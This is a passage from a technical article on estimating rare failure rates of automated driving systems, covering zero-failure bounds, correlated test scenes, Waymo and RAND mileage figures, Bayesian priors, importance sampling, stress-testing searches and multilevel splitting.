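| 1 | 1,000 | 3,000 in a million |

The formula describes variance, so using its result in the zero-failure bound is an approximation. A simple case suggests that the approximation is reasonable. In this case, a small share of scenes are vulnerable, 10% of perturbations cause a failure in those scenes, and the other scenes never fail. The correlation is then about 0.1. With 1,000 perturbations per scene, a vulnerable scene would almost certainly produce a failure, so a test with no failures means that none of the 1,000 scenes was vulnerable. At 95% confidence, at most 0.3% of all scenes are vulnerable. Since 10% of perturbations cause a failure in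 those scenes, the overall failure rate is at most 0.03%, which matches the 300 in a million in the table.

### Why a clean test leaves the correlation unknown

A tester estimates ρ by checking whether failures cluster in a few scenes. If there are no failures, the observed rate is zero in every scene, and the formula for ρ becomes zero divided by zero. The same million clean runs could come from a system whose failures are spread evenly over all scenes or from one that always fails in one scene out of 2,000. The tester therefore can't use the test results to choose among the bounds in the table, which differ by a factor of 1,000.

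The cautious solution is to count each scene as one trial. The failure rate can't exceed the share of scenes in which at least one of the perturbations causes a failure, and 1,000 scenes without a failure bound that share at 0.3%. This bound holds however strongly failures within a scene are correlated.

Claiming a smaller upper bound on the failure rate requires other evidence about ρ, and the best source is probably an earlier version of the system that did fail. Suppose it failed 40 times when tested on 1,000 perturbations of each of 1,000 scenes, with ten failures in each of four scenes. Given one failure, nine of the other 999 perturbations of that scene also failed, so ρ is about 0.009. The million runs were then equivalent to about 100,000 independent ones, because the failures came in groups of ten. Forty failures in 40 different scenes would have shown no sign of clustering. But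 four scenes provide little data for an estimate, and the new version may fail for other reasons, so it would be wise to use a value of ρ well above the estimate.

Applying stronger perturbations or counting milder failures, such as a lost track, will produce more failures to count. But these failures may be correlated differently from the rare ones that matter, for example if random noise scatters the mild failures while the serious ones all come from a few awkward junctions.

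Scenes can also depend on one another. A thousand clips cut from 20 drives share only 20 sets of weather, camera settings and roads. If those conditions cause the failures, the campaign has closer to 20 independent trials, and a test with no failures can only bound the failure rate at 14%. It is safest to count the largest group of scenes that could share a cause of failure as one trial, such as all the clips from one drive or one junction.

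### New scenes or new perturbations

New scenes carry more information than new perturbations, but they usually cost more, since someone has to record, label or build them. If preparing a scene costs *c*ₛ and running one perturbation costs *c*ₚ, the number of perturbations per scene that gives the most information for a fixed budget is

$$m^{*} = \sqrt{\frac{c_s}{c_p}\cdot\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

If preparing a new scene costs as much as 100 runs and ρ is 0.1, the best number of perturbations per scene is 30. The design that runs 1,000 perturbations of each of 1,000 scenes costs as much as 1.1 million runs. For the same money, a tester could prepare about 8,460 scenes and run 30 perturbations of each. This second design has about a quarter as many runs, but they are equivalent to about 65,000 independent trials, compared with 9,900 for the first.

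The tester has to guess ρ to use this formula, but a wrong guess loses only a modest share of the information. If ρ were 0.01, the best design would use about 100 perturbations per scene, and using 30 would lose about 29% of the information. If ρ were 0.5, the best number would be 10, and using 30 would lose about 10%, while the original design with 1,000 would lose almost 90%.

When software can generate new scenes with almost no time or money, it is best to test one perturbation per scene. Generated scenes may also have hidden similarities, for instance if they all use the same three models of stop sign.

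### Stopping early

Suppose a tester plans three million trials with no failures allowed, and one trial fails. According to the table above, one failure in 4.74 million trials is also good enough, so the tester continues to 4.74 million. If a second trial fails, the tester extends the test to 6.30 million.

Each of these three tests, planned on its own, has a 5% chance of passing a system whose failure rate is exactly at the limit. Across all three, such a system has a 9.4% chance of passing at least one, and further extensions would raise that chance.

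The tester can avoid this by splitting the 5% among the planned checks beforehand. With two checks at 2.5% each, the system passes if it has no failures after 3.69 million trials, or at most one after 5.57 million. The total chance of wrongly passing a system at the limit is no more than 5%, but the first check takes 23% more trials than a single check at 5% would.

A tester can reasonably stop a test once the system has clearly failed, but doing so biases the estimated failure rate. Someone who always stops at the first failure and reports one divided by the number of trials will sometimes hit a failure very early and report a rate that is far too high. If the true rate is one in a million, these estimates average about 14 times the true rate. Stopping at the eleventh failure and reporting 10/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the total number of trials, removes the bias.

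The same problem arises with road data when a company chooses which months to report. In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues recommend that researchers justify their reporting periods and publish benchmarks in advance. They work at Waymo, which has an interest in the outcome, but their advice is sound for any tester.

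### Retesting after a fix, and testing many versions

After a failure, engineers fix the cause and run the same test again. A clean second run confirms that the fix works on the failed case and hasn't broken any of the others. But it does not provide a new 3/*n* bound, because the engineers used those cases to make the fix.

If a system fails once in 100,000 trials, from thousands of unrelated causes, a test of a million trials will find about ten failures. If engineers repair only those ten cases and rerun the same test, it will show no failures, and 3/*n* would suggest a rate below three in a million. The true rate would still be almost ten in a million. A fix that removes a broad cause would lower the rate much more, but measuring by how much requires newly drawn cases. So a campaign needs one set of cases for finding and fixing faults, which engineers can reuse freely, and another that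 they keep back for the final bound. If the system fails on the held-back cases and the engineers study why, those cases move to the first set and the tester has to draw new ones.

Testing many versions creates a similar problem, even if nobody looks at the failures. If 20 versions all have a failure rate exactly at the limit and each is tested independently at 95% confidence, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. To keep the overall risk at 5%, each version could be tested at 99.75% confidence, which needs 5.99/*p* trials, twice as many as at 95%. Picking the best version with a smaller test and then testing only that version on new cases usually takes fewer trials.

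Pooling trials across software releases gives a larger sample, but the resulting failure rate is an average over those releases, and the latest one may be better or worse. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases in its published safety figures because splitting them would leave too few miles per release for firm conclusions. It evaluates each release separately before putting it on the road.

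### The RAND calculation and what fleets have driven since

Kalra and Paddock made the best-known use of the zero-failure formula for self-driving cars. They treated each mile as a trial and calculated how far the cars would have to drive without a death to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, and dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

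Estimating the rate to within 20% at 95% confidence would take far longer. A fleet would have to drive until about 96 people had died in its crashes, since (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96. At the human fatality rate, this would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars. At the time, Google's test fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving alone and would need other methods. Their result is one of the main arguments for testing in simulation.

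The 12.5-year figure depends on fleet size. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, noted that 10,000 cars would cover the distance in six weeks. But those cars would already be on public roads, so the evidence would come after the decision to release them.

Waymo's *First Million Rider-Only Miles* (2023) reported that its cars had passed one million miles with nobody behind the wheel in January of that year. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had reached 271.3 million. That exceeds the RAND distance, which falls to 250 million miles when calculated with the 2024 US death rate of 1.20 per 100 million miles given by Scanlon and colleagues.

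For the comparison, 250 million miles is enough only if nobody dies in the fleet's crashes. One death raises the requirement to 395 million miles, and two raise it to 525 million. Waymo says it still has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths in the areas where it operates.

For less severe outcomes, the data are already strong. Waymo's figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or a death in its 271.3 million miles, against about 58 for average human drivers over the same distance in the same places. With three events, the 95% upper bound is 7.75 divided by the mileage, or 0.029 per million miles. The human rate is 0.21 per million miles, about seven times that bound. IIHS, an American road safety institute funded by insurers, independently studied about 50 million miles. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according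 to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The Waymo rate rests on about 64 crashes, which gives it a relative error of around 12%.

In 2016 Paddock said that even 10 million miles would not be enough for statistical conclusions about safety, as Automotive Fleet reported. That was right for deaths but too pessimistic for injuries. At the rates Waymo now publishes, its cars would have about seven injury crashes in 10 million miles, compared with about 38 for human drivers, a difference large enough to be clear over that distance.

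This calculation is possible for few other companies. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, US rules require operators of automated cars to report crashes but not miles, and a crash rate needs both. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily.

A large total can also include too little testing in a particular condition. Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide in November 2026 after repeated incidents in construction zones (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). If a fleet drives one mile in 1,000 in some condition, 271 million miles include only 271,000 miles of it. Even with no failures in those miles, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about one per 90,000 miles.

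### Adding evidence from before the test

Testers usually know something about the failure rate before they begin, for example from testing an earlier version or individual parts. Bayesian methods can include this evidence in a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and then update the prior with the new test results.

A common choice is the beta distribution, whose two parameters behave like counts of failures and successes. If the prior is Beta(*a*, *b*) and the test has *k* failures in *n* trials, the updated distribution is

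$$p \mid \text{data} \sim \text{Beta}(a+k,\; b+n-k)$$

The Bayesian 95% bound is the value that *p* lies below with 95% probability under this distribution. Unlike a confidence bound, it gives a probability for the failure rate itself, which many people want, but that probability depends on accepting the prior.

With the flat prior Beta(1, 1), which treats all failure rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely, a clean test gives a bound of about 3/*n*, the same as before. Beta(½, ½), another standard prior, gives 1.92/*n*. Switching from the first prior to the second would let the tester reach the same bound with over a third fewer trials, even though both are supposed to be uninformative.

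The savings are larger when the prior comes from real evidence. Suppose the previous version passed two million trials without a failure. If the tester starts from a flat prior and counts those trials in full, bounding the new version's failure rate at one in a million takes one million clean trials instead of three million. A more cautious tester could count each old trial as a quarter of a trial and would need 2.5 million new ones.

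The objection to counting the old trials is that they tested a different system. Retraining a neural network can change its behaviour on any input, including inputs the old version handled well. The formula doesn't determine how much weight the old trials should get, and the developer who chooses the weight usually wants to release the car. At the extreme, a prior that gives zero probability to every failure rate above one in a million will produce a passing result no matter how many failures occur.

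Including the old version's clean trials can make the bound too low if the new version fails. Suppose the new version fails three times in its million trials. The ordinary 95% upper bound is 7.75 in a million. With the old version's two million clean trials included, the Bayesian bound falls to 2.6 in a million, which is below the observed rate of three in a million. If the two versions had the same failure rate, there would be only a 1 in 27 chance of all three failures occurring in the new version's trials, which make up a third of the total. A tester who sees a split like that should drop the old evidence. Even after a clean test, readers need to see the bounds with and without the prior side by side.

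## Sampling dangerous inputs more often and correcting for it

In direct sampling, nearly all trials use inputs that the system handles easily. Importance sampling draws dangerous inputs more often than they occur on the road, then weights each failure to correct for the oversampling.

In the earlier example, 10% of encounters took place on wet nights and produced more than 90% of the failures. A tester could make wet nights 90% of the trials. Each wet-night failure would then count as 0.1/0.9, or one ninth of a failure, because wet nights are nine times as common in the test as on the road. Each failure in clear daylight would count as 0.9/0.1, or nine failures.

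### Where the weights come from

Let *x* be everything that a trial draws at random, and *p*(*x*) its probability density under the stated distributions of scenes and perturbations. The tester draws from a different density *g*(*x*), the proposal distribution. Multiplying and dividing by *g*(*x*) leaves the failure rate unchanged:

$$p_{\text{fail}} = \int \mathbf{1}\{x \text{ fails}\}\,p(x)\,dx = \int \mathbf{1}\{x \text{ fails}\}\,\frac{p(x)}{g(x)}\,g(x)\,dx$$

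The right-hand side is an average over draws from *g*, so the tester can estimate it from *n* such draws:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,\mathbf{1}\{x_i \text{ fails}\}, \qquad w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{g(x)}$$

This estimate is correct on average as long as *g* can produce every failing input that *p* can. Its random error depends on the choice of *g*. The ideal proposal would draw only failing inputs, in proportion to *p*. Every weight would then equal *p*<sub>fail</sub>, so a single draw would give the exact answer. Building this proposal requires already knowing *p*<sub>fail</sub>, so practical methods try to approximate it.

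### A failure at 4.75 standard deviations

Suppose each trial has one random disturbance, such as an error in a measured position, drawn from a standard normal distribution. The system fails when the disturbance exceeds 4.75, which happens about once in a million trials. Direct sampling needs about 98 million draws to estimate that rate with a relative error of 10%.

Now let the tester draw from a normal distribution of the same width centred at 4.75. About half the draws fail, and the weight is

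$$w(x) = \frac{e^{-x^2/2}}{e^{-(x-4.75)^2/2}} = e^{-4.75x + 11.28}$$

A draw of exactly 4.75 has a weight of 12.6 millionths, a draw of 5 has 3.8 millionths, and a draw of 6 has only 0.03 millionths. A draw of 4 adds nothing, because the system doesn't fail there. With Φ̄(*z*) as the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds *z*, the number of draws needed for a relative error ε is

$$n = \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\frac{e^{4.75^2}\,\bar\Phi(9.5)}{p_{\text{fail}}^2} - 1\right) \approx \frac{5.4}{\varepsilon^2}$$

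Reaching a 10% error takes about 540 draws, 180,000 times fewer than direct sampling. The reduction is smaller for more common failures. At a failure rate of one in a thousand, the same approach would need about 290 times fewer draws. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) reports a similar pattern for simulated driving, with a gain of about two times for fairly common failures and hundreds of times for rare ones.

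Matching the proposal too closely to the failures can give the estimate infinite variance. The failing disturbances have a mean of 4.95 and a standard deviation of 0.19, and 85% of draws from a normal distribution with those values would fail. But this distribution falls off much faster than the original one, so the weight *p*/*g* grows without limit for large disturbances. To keep the estimate's variance finite, the proposal's variance has to be more than half that of the original distribution. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) prove in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* that the closely fitted proposal needs very few draws to get near the true rate, but they suspect that with large samples it converges more slowly than direct sampling.

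### Learning a proposal in rounds

In a driving simulator, nobody knows in advance where the failures lie. The cross-entropy method finds them gradually, using a safety margin such as the smallest distance between two vehicles:

1. Draw a batch of inputs from the current proposal, starting with the original distribution, and run them.
2. Keep the runs with the lowest margins, for example the worst 10%. If more than 10% already fail, keep all the failures.
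3. Weight the kept runs by *p*/*g* and fit a new proposal to them.
4. Repeat until the proposal often produces real failures, then draw a fresh batch for the final estimate.

In the one-dimensional example, with a proposal of fixed width, the new centre is the weighted average of the kept draws. Ignoring random variation, the worst 10% of the first batch lie above 1.28 and average 1.75. The second batch, drawn around 1.75, has its worst 10% above 3.04, which moves the centre to 3.32. The third batch moves it to 4.80, and half the draws from a proposal centred there fail. With batches of 1,000, the tester needs 3,000 runs to find a good proposal for a failure that direct sampling would produce about once in a million runs.

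The method is named after its fitting step, which minimises the cross-entropy between the failure distribution *p*\* and the proposal *g*. This is equivalent to minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence *D*, the average of log(*p*\*/*g*) over *p*\*. Beh and colleagues build on a result by Chatterjee and Diaconis that importance sampling needs roughly *e*<sup>*D*</sup> draws. For direct sampling, *e*<sup>*D*</sup> is exactly 1/*p*<sub>fail</sub>.

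### A complete driving system in simulated traffic

In 2018, O'Kelly and colleagues used the cross-entropy method to test two complete driving systems. Their simulator reproduced about 2 kilometres of the I-80 highway in California, with the car under test driving among five others. The random inputs were the other cars' starting positions, speeds and driving habits, which the team learned from recordings of real traffic. The team did not randomly perturb the sensors, but one of the systems drove from rendered camera images, so its perception errors could affect the result.

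The team counted a run as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a threshold. The learned proposals put the other cars around the tested one and made those behind it about 20% faster. They produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as direct sampling. For the system without a camera, the estimates were (in dangerous runs per million, with standard errors):

| Time to collision below | Direct, 1.3 million runs | Direct, 100,000 runs | Importance sampling, 100,000 runs |
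|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 s | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 20 ± 14 | 19.8 ± 8.9 |
| 0.15 s | 81 ± 8 | 100 ± 32 | 66 ± 15 |
| 0.19 s | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,320 ± 115 | 1,080 ± 95 |
| 0.20 s | 1,860 ± 38 | 1,850 ± 136 | 1,640 ± 140 |

The advantage disappears for the most common event. The table also leaves out the 500,000 runs (100 rounds of 5,000) used to learn the proposal. If the tester had spent all 600,000 runs on direct sampling, the standard error for the rarest event would have been about 4.6 per million instead of 8.9. Learning took far fewer runs for the camera-based system, at 20 rounds of 1,000. With 50,000 runs for the estimate, that system's standard error for the rarest event was 18 per million, compared with 46 for direct sampling.

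These gains are far smaller than the 180,000 in the one-dimensional example, partly because the events were more common and partly because the team had to search over about 500 random quantities. They also kept the proposal close to the original distribution, partly so the weights would stay numerically stable.

Across the two systems, the importance-sampling estimate was below the best direct estimate in seven of eight comparisons, in two of them by about 2.5 standard errors. The comparisons overlap, which weakens this evidence, but importance sampling tends to underestimate when the proposal distribution is imperfect.

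### A braking test with three very different answers

The braking experiment by Innes and Ramamoorthy shows how large such an error can be. In their simulation, one car follows another at 70 km/h, 15 metres behind. The car in front stops abruptly, and the one behind makes an emergency stop if it detects an obstacle within 10 metres. Each run has 100 frames, 0.05 seconds apart. The only random inputs are the detector's hits and misses, which come from a perception error model.

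A proposal for this test has to change the probability of a miss. The weight of a run is a product over its frames:

$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{100} \frac{P(\text{detector output}_t \mid \text{situation}_t)}{G(\text{detector output}_t \mid \text{situation}_t)}$$

*P* is the probability from the error model and *G* is the probability from the proposal. Small differences in the ratio *P*/*G* multiply across frames. If the ratio is 1.1 in every frame of one 100-frame run and 0.9 in every frame of another, the weights of the two runs differ by a factor of about 500 million.

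Their simple proposal was to detect the obstacle half the time, whatever the situation. Their adaptive proposal was a small neural network that set the detection probability from the distance to the car in front. They trained it in ten rounds of 100 runs, then used 100 new runs for the estimate. During training they raised the weights to the power 0.1, because otherwise a few runs would have dominated and the search could have stalled. The final estimate used the full weights.

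| Proposal | Runs | Crashes | Estimated crash probability | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (direct sampling) | 100 | 0 | 0 | – |
| None (direct sampling) | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 50% detection | 100 | 77 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸ | 0.5 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| 50% detection | 1,000 | 748 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Adaptive | 100 | 52 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The importance-sampling rows are averages of ten repetitions. With 100 runs, the 50% proposal produced the highest proportion of crashes and the smallest relative error, about 18%. Its estimate of 10⁻⁴⁸ is far too low, although a tester who saw only that row might think it was precise. The crashes from the adaptive proposal had a typical probability of about 10⁻¹⁸ each under the error model. The total crash probability can't be smaller than that of a single crashing run, so the 10⁻⁴⁸ estimate is wrong by at least 29 orders of magnitude.

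The 50% proposal fails because it makes the detector miss the obstacle in many frames where a miss makes no difference. For a detector that is right 99% of the time, each needless miss makes a run about 100 times less likely. The adaptive proposal kept the detection probability at 98% to 99.9% while the cars were far apart and lowered it only as they got close. Crashes from the 50% proposal were on average 10⁶⁹ times less likely than crashes from the adaptive one. The 50% proposal's estimate would be correct on average over infinitely many repetitions, but nearly all of that average comes from crashes with few needless misses, which the proposal almost never samples.

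The *e*<sup>*D*</sup> rule roughly estimates how many runs would be enough. With the published likelihoods, it gives about 10²⁶ runs for the 50% proposal, while direct sampling would need about 10¹⁴. So a proposal that crashes the car in three of every four runs can still need far more runs than direct sampling.

The adaptive estimate is far better but still imprecise. Its standard error across ten repetitions was 76%, which means that one repetition contributed more than 60% of the total. The smoothed safety margin gave a steadier result, with a standard error of about 27%. The team could not check either estimate by direct sampling.

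In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) also choose each disturbance based on the current situation. They maintain a set of runs and tend to replace them with new ones closer to likely failures, rather than keeping only the worst runs in each round. They report more accurate estimates than direct sampling and earlier importance-sampling methods on four test systems.

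### How to recognise a bad estimate

A tester can check whether a few weights dominate by computing the effective sample size over the failing runs:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size equals the number of failures if all the weights are the same, and is close to one if a single failure supplies nearly the whole estimate. If it is below about ten, the standard error means very little. In the one-dimensional example, 540 draws produce about 270 failures with an effective sample size of around 85, well above that level.

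An estimate is also suspect if it changes a lot between repetitions or keeps rising as the tester adds runs. The 50% proposal's estimate rose by a factor of 18,000 with ten times as many runs, whereas a sound estimate would have stayed about the same and become more precise. Finding many failures doesn't show that the estimate is right, since Beh and colleagues prove that the number of failures can grow without limit while the estimate remains wrong.

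Missed failure regions are harder to detect. Suppose the system in the one-dimensional example also fails when the disturbance is below −4.5, which makes the true failure rate 4.4 in a million. A proposal centred at 4.75 would produce a value below −4.5 about once in 10²⁰ draws, so the tester would still estimate one in a million. The relative error would still appear to be 10%, the effective sample size would still be 85, and repeated runs would agree. Arief, Huang and colleagues prove a general version of this result in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) and warn that black-box methods can underestimate a failure rate without any sign that the estimate is wrong.

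A tester who knows about both regions can easily fix this by drawing half the inputs from a normal distribution centred at 4.75 and half from one centred at −4.5, which gives a 10% error with about 690 draws. But a learned proposal can concentrate on the wrong regions. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a driving scenario in which the cross-entropy method drew too few failures from two regions and too many from a rare one between them.

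Some regions can be missed with little effect on the estimate. If the second region began at −7 instead of −4.5, it would add only about one part in a million to the failure rate. It would still increase the theoretical variance enormously, because a draw from it would have a huge weight. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) argues for this kind of reason that a proposal often doesn't need to cover every region. But it is hard for a tester to know that a region is negligible before sampling it.

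To check the proposal, the tester can relax the definition of failure until direct sampling produces a few hundred cases, for example by counting all runs in which the cars come within 5 metres of each other. The tester can then see whether the proposal reproduces the failure rate from direct sampling and covers the same kinds of run. Another useful check is to learn the proposal several times from different random starts. Neither check will find a region that appears only among the most extreme failures.

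### Guarantees for a limited number of runs

The usual standard error is reliable only for large samples, and nobody can say in advance how large they must be. Several 2026 papers try to replace it with a bound that holds for a stated number of runs.

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, first limit the weights. They draw a share α of the inputs from a distribution *s* concentrated on likely failures and the rest from the original distribution:

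$$g(x) = \alpha\,s(x) + (1-\alpha)\,p(x)$$

Since *g* is never less than (1 − α)*p*, no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). With half the draws from each, the largest possible weight is 2. The upper confidence bound, which the true failure rate exceeds with probability at most β, is then

$$\hat p + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat V \ln(2/\beta)}{n}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\beta)}{3(n-1)}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\alpha}$$

where *V̂* is the sample variance of the weighted results. In a cruise-control simulation with a failure rate of 0.845%, the gap between the bound and the true rate shrank roughly in proportion to 1/*n*, compared with 1/√*n* for direct sampling. For a simulated quadrotor with a failure rate of about 1.37%, a million runs gave a bound of 1.38%, against 1.43% with direct sampling.

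For very rare failures, the last term removes the advantage. At 95% confidence and α = 0.5, it is about 17/*n*, even if the estimate and its variance are zero. Bounding a failure rate at one in a million would therefore take at least 17 million runs, while direct sampling needs three million runs without a failure. The bound must hold even if there are failures where *s* doesn't sample, and those can only be found through the draws from the original distribution.

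A tester can get a smaller bound by assuming something about where failures lie. Arief and colleagues train a classifier to mark out a region meant to contain every failure, then get an upper bound by applying importance sampling to the whole region. Their guarantee that the region contains every failure requires that making a dangerous input more extreme never makes it safe. This is plausible for fog density but less so for position errors, where a moderate error might put another car in the tested car's lane and a larger one might put it safely beyond it.

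*Partition Function Estimation under Bounded f-Divergence* (2026) uses other measures of how far the proposal is from the original distribution to give bounds that apply even when the weights have infinite variance. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) notes that a tester who keeps drawing samples until the estimate settles needs a bound that holds at every possible stopping time. An ordinary confidence interval does not hold at every stopping time, for the same reason that extending a direct test after a failure is misleading.

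### Searching for failures

Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating how often failures occur. The first two are searches that can help an engineer fix the system, but the share of searches that succeed is not the system's failure rate.

Adaptive stress testing searches for likely failures. A reinforcement-learning agent chooses a disturbance at each step and receives the logarithm of its probability as a reward, plus a large penalty if the run ends without a failure. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the agent gets the highest total reward by causing a failure with the most probable sequence of disturbances it can find.

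*How Do We Fail?* (Delecki, Itkina and colleagues, 2022) applied this idea to LiDAR perception, using 123 recorded driving scenes and a physical model of rain. The system failed if it lost track of a vehicle, misplaced it by more than 2 metres, or predicted its path wrongly by more than 15 metres. In heavy rain, the search found a failure in 51.2% of the scenes, compared with 25.1% for random sampling. In a simpler test in which LiDAR points could disappear at random, the search removed 15 points from the front of one vehicle. The detector's estimate of the vehicle's heading then changed by almost 180 degrees, and the system predicted that the vehicle would drive the opposite way.

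Diffusion-based failure sampling uses a diffusion model, the kind of neural network behind many image generators, to find a variety of failures. The model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a sequence of disturbances remains. In *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) train the model to produce disturbances for a requested safety margin. In each round, they simulate the system under these disturbances, lower the margin so that only the worst 30% to 50% of runs fall below it, and retrain the model on those runs.

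Their tests include a simulated lunar lander, for which they measured a true failure rate of 5.6 × 10⁻⁷ with two billion direct runs. These runs took the equivalent of 520 days on one processor core. After training, adaptive stress testing made the lander fail in 91% of runs and the diffusion model in 67%. But the failures from stress testing resembled only 3% of the real ones, while those from the diffusion model resembled 88%.

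A search can still help with an estimate. If it finds a likely failure that the proposal would almost never draw, the tester can add a component to the proposal in that region. The estimate then has to come from new draws with the proper weights.

### No collisions in 2,000 runs, and 94.6% in 300

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) runs both searches on a commercial driving system for trucks, in a project with Torc Robotics. In the simulated scenario, another vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck on a highway, and random noise changes where the truck perceives that vehicle to be.

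| Method | Runs | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | 2,000 | 0% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 3.1% |

Only the first row is evidence of how often the truck would collide under the assumed noise. It had no collisions in 2,000 runs, which puts the 95% upper bound on the collision rate at 0.15%. Even the diffusion model's 3.1% is about 20 times that bound, because the model samples dangerous noise far more often than the assumed distribution does.

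The collision percentage in stress testing also depends heavily on how the engineers set up the search. While tuning it, the team changed the learning rate, which controls how much the agent adjusts after each batch of experience. With the truck's own software unchanged, the truck collided in 3% of runs at a learning rate of 0.001, 96% at 0.0003 and 3% at 0.00005.

Estimating a failure rate from the collisions would require weights, and despite its title the paper doesn't report a weighted estimate. Weighting the stress-testing runs would probably give a severe underestimate, as with the 50% detector. The collisions in those runs mostly followed one pattern, and their noise was far less likely than the noise in the diffusion model's collisions. The diffusion model produced nine collisions and ten near misses. The team classed five of the collisions as planner failures and four as physically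 unavoidable once the danger arose.

Even a correctly weighted estimate would apply only to the noise the team assumed. They drew each position error from a normal distribution centred on zero. Along the road, its standard deviation is 1 metre plus 2% of the distance to the other vehicle, or 2 metres at a distance of 50 metres. Across the road, it starts at 0.2 metres and grows more slowly. They chose this distribution without measuring a real sensor and describe it as an upper bound, reasoning that a sensor with smaller errors should be at least as safe.

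That reasoning limits the size of each error but not how long it lasts. The model treats errors in successive steps as independent, so they largely cancel out. A badly calibrated sensor, however, might place the other vehicle 0.2 metres too far to the left in every frame. Each error is one standard deviation, well within the assumed range, but under the model the chance that 20 errors in a row average at least 0.2 metres to the left is about four in a million. A real sensor could therefore meet the specification in every frame and still cause collisions more often than the model predicts.

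The assumed noise also changes only the position of the nearest vehicle. It doesn't include missed vehicles, phantom vehicles, wrong speeds or delays, so a bound calculated from it would not cover collisions caused by those errors.

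## Reaching rare failures in stages

Multilevel splitting, which many engineers know as subset simulation, is an alternative to importance sampling that needs neither a proposal distribution nor weights. The tester starts with ordinary draws, picks out those that came closest to failing, searches around them for worse ones, and repeats this until some fail. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (Cérou and Guyader, 2014) traces the idea to studies of particles and polymer molecules in the 1950s.

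### The steps of a run

1. Draw *N* inputs from the stated distribution, run the system on each, and score how close it came to failing. A safety margin with its sign reversed will do, so that higher scores are worse.
2. Keep the worst tenth. The lowest score among them becomes the new threshold.
3. Copy the kept inputs at random until there are *N* again.
4. Move each copy by a series of small random steps, without letting it fall back below the threshold.
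5. Repeat from step 2 until the threshold reaches actual failure, then count the share of samples that fail.

With *S* as the score, *L*₁ to *L*<sub>K</sub> as the thresholds and *L*<sub>K</sub> as the point of failure, the failure rate is a product of stage probabilities:

$$p_{\text{fail}} = P(S \ge L_1)\; P(S \ge L_2 \mid S \ge L_1)\cdots P(S \ge L_K \mid S \ge L_{K-1})$$

Every factor except the last is one tenth, because the tester sets the thresholds that way. The last factor is the share counted in step 5.

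The moves in step 4 have to respect the perturbation distribution, or the copies would drift towards inputs that hardly ever occur. The usual rule is called Metropolis–Hastings. From a sample *x*, the software proposes a nearby input *x*′. If *x*′ is below the threshold, the sample stays where it is. Otherwise it moves with probability *p*(*x*′)/*p*(*x*), or always if *x*′ is the more likely of the two. (This simple form assumes that a step from *x* to *x*′ is as likely to come up as the reverse.)

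In the earlier one-dimensional example, the system fails when a standard normal disturbance exceeds 4.75, about once in a million trials. The first threshold is 1.28. A copy at 1.5 stays there if the proposal is 1.2, which is below the threshold, and always moves if the proposal is 1.4. If the proposal is 1.7, the copy moves 73% of the time, because a disturbance of 1.7 is 0.73 times as likely as one of 1.5. Ignoring random variation, the later thresholds are 2.33, 3.09, 3.72, 4.26 and 4.75, so the tester reaches the one-in-a-million failure probability in six stages.

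### Error and cost

If the samples in each stage are independent, each factor of one tenth has a relative variance of 9/*N*, and the variances of the stages add up. For six stages of 1,000 samples,

$$\text{relative error} \approx \sqrt{\frac{6 \times 9}{1000}} \approx 23\%$$

This ideal figure assumes that the moves make each copy independent of its starting point, that the score varies continuously without ties, and that *N* is large. Cérou and Guyader prove that for large *N*, choosing the thresholds during the run loses no precision compared with the best fixed thresholds. Their formula also has extra terms for moves that leave a copy dependent on its parent, so the real error will usually be above 23%. *Central Limit Theorem for Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Estimators in an Idealized Setting* (Bréhier, Goudenège and Tudela, 2015) shows that in the ideal case the distribution of the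 estimates approaches a bell curve as *N* grows, which justifies ordinary confidence intervals.

Each proposed move also requires a run of the system to check the new score. The first stage takes 1,000 runs, and each of the other five takes 1,000 runs multiplied by the number of moves per sample. Direct sampling would need about 18.5 million runs for a 23% error.

| Moves per sample | Total runs | Reduction compared with direct sampling |
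|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51,000 | 360 times |
| 100 | 501,000 | 37 times |
| 1,000 | 5 million | 3.7 times |

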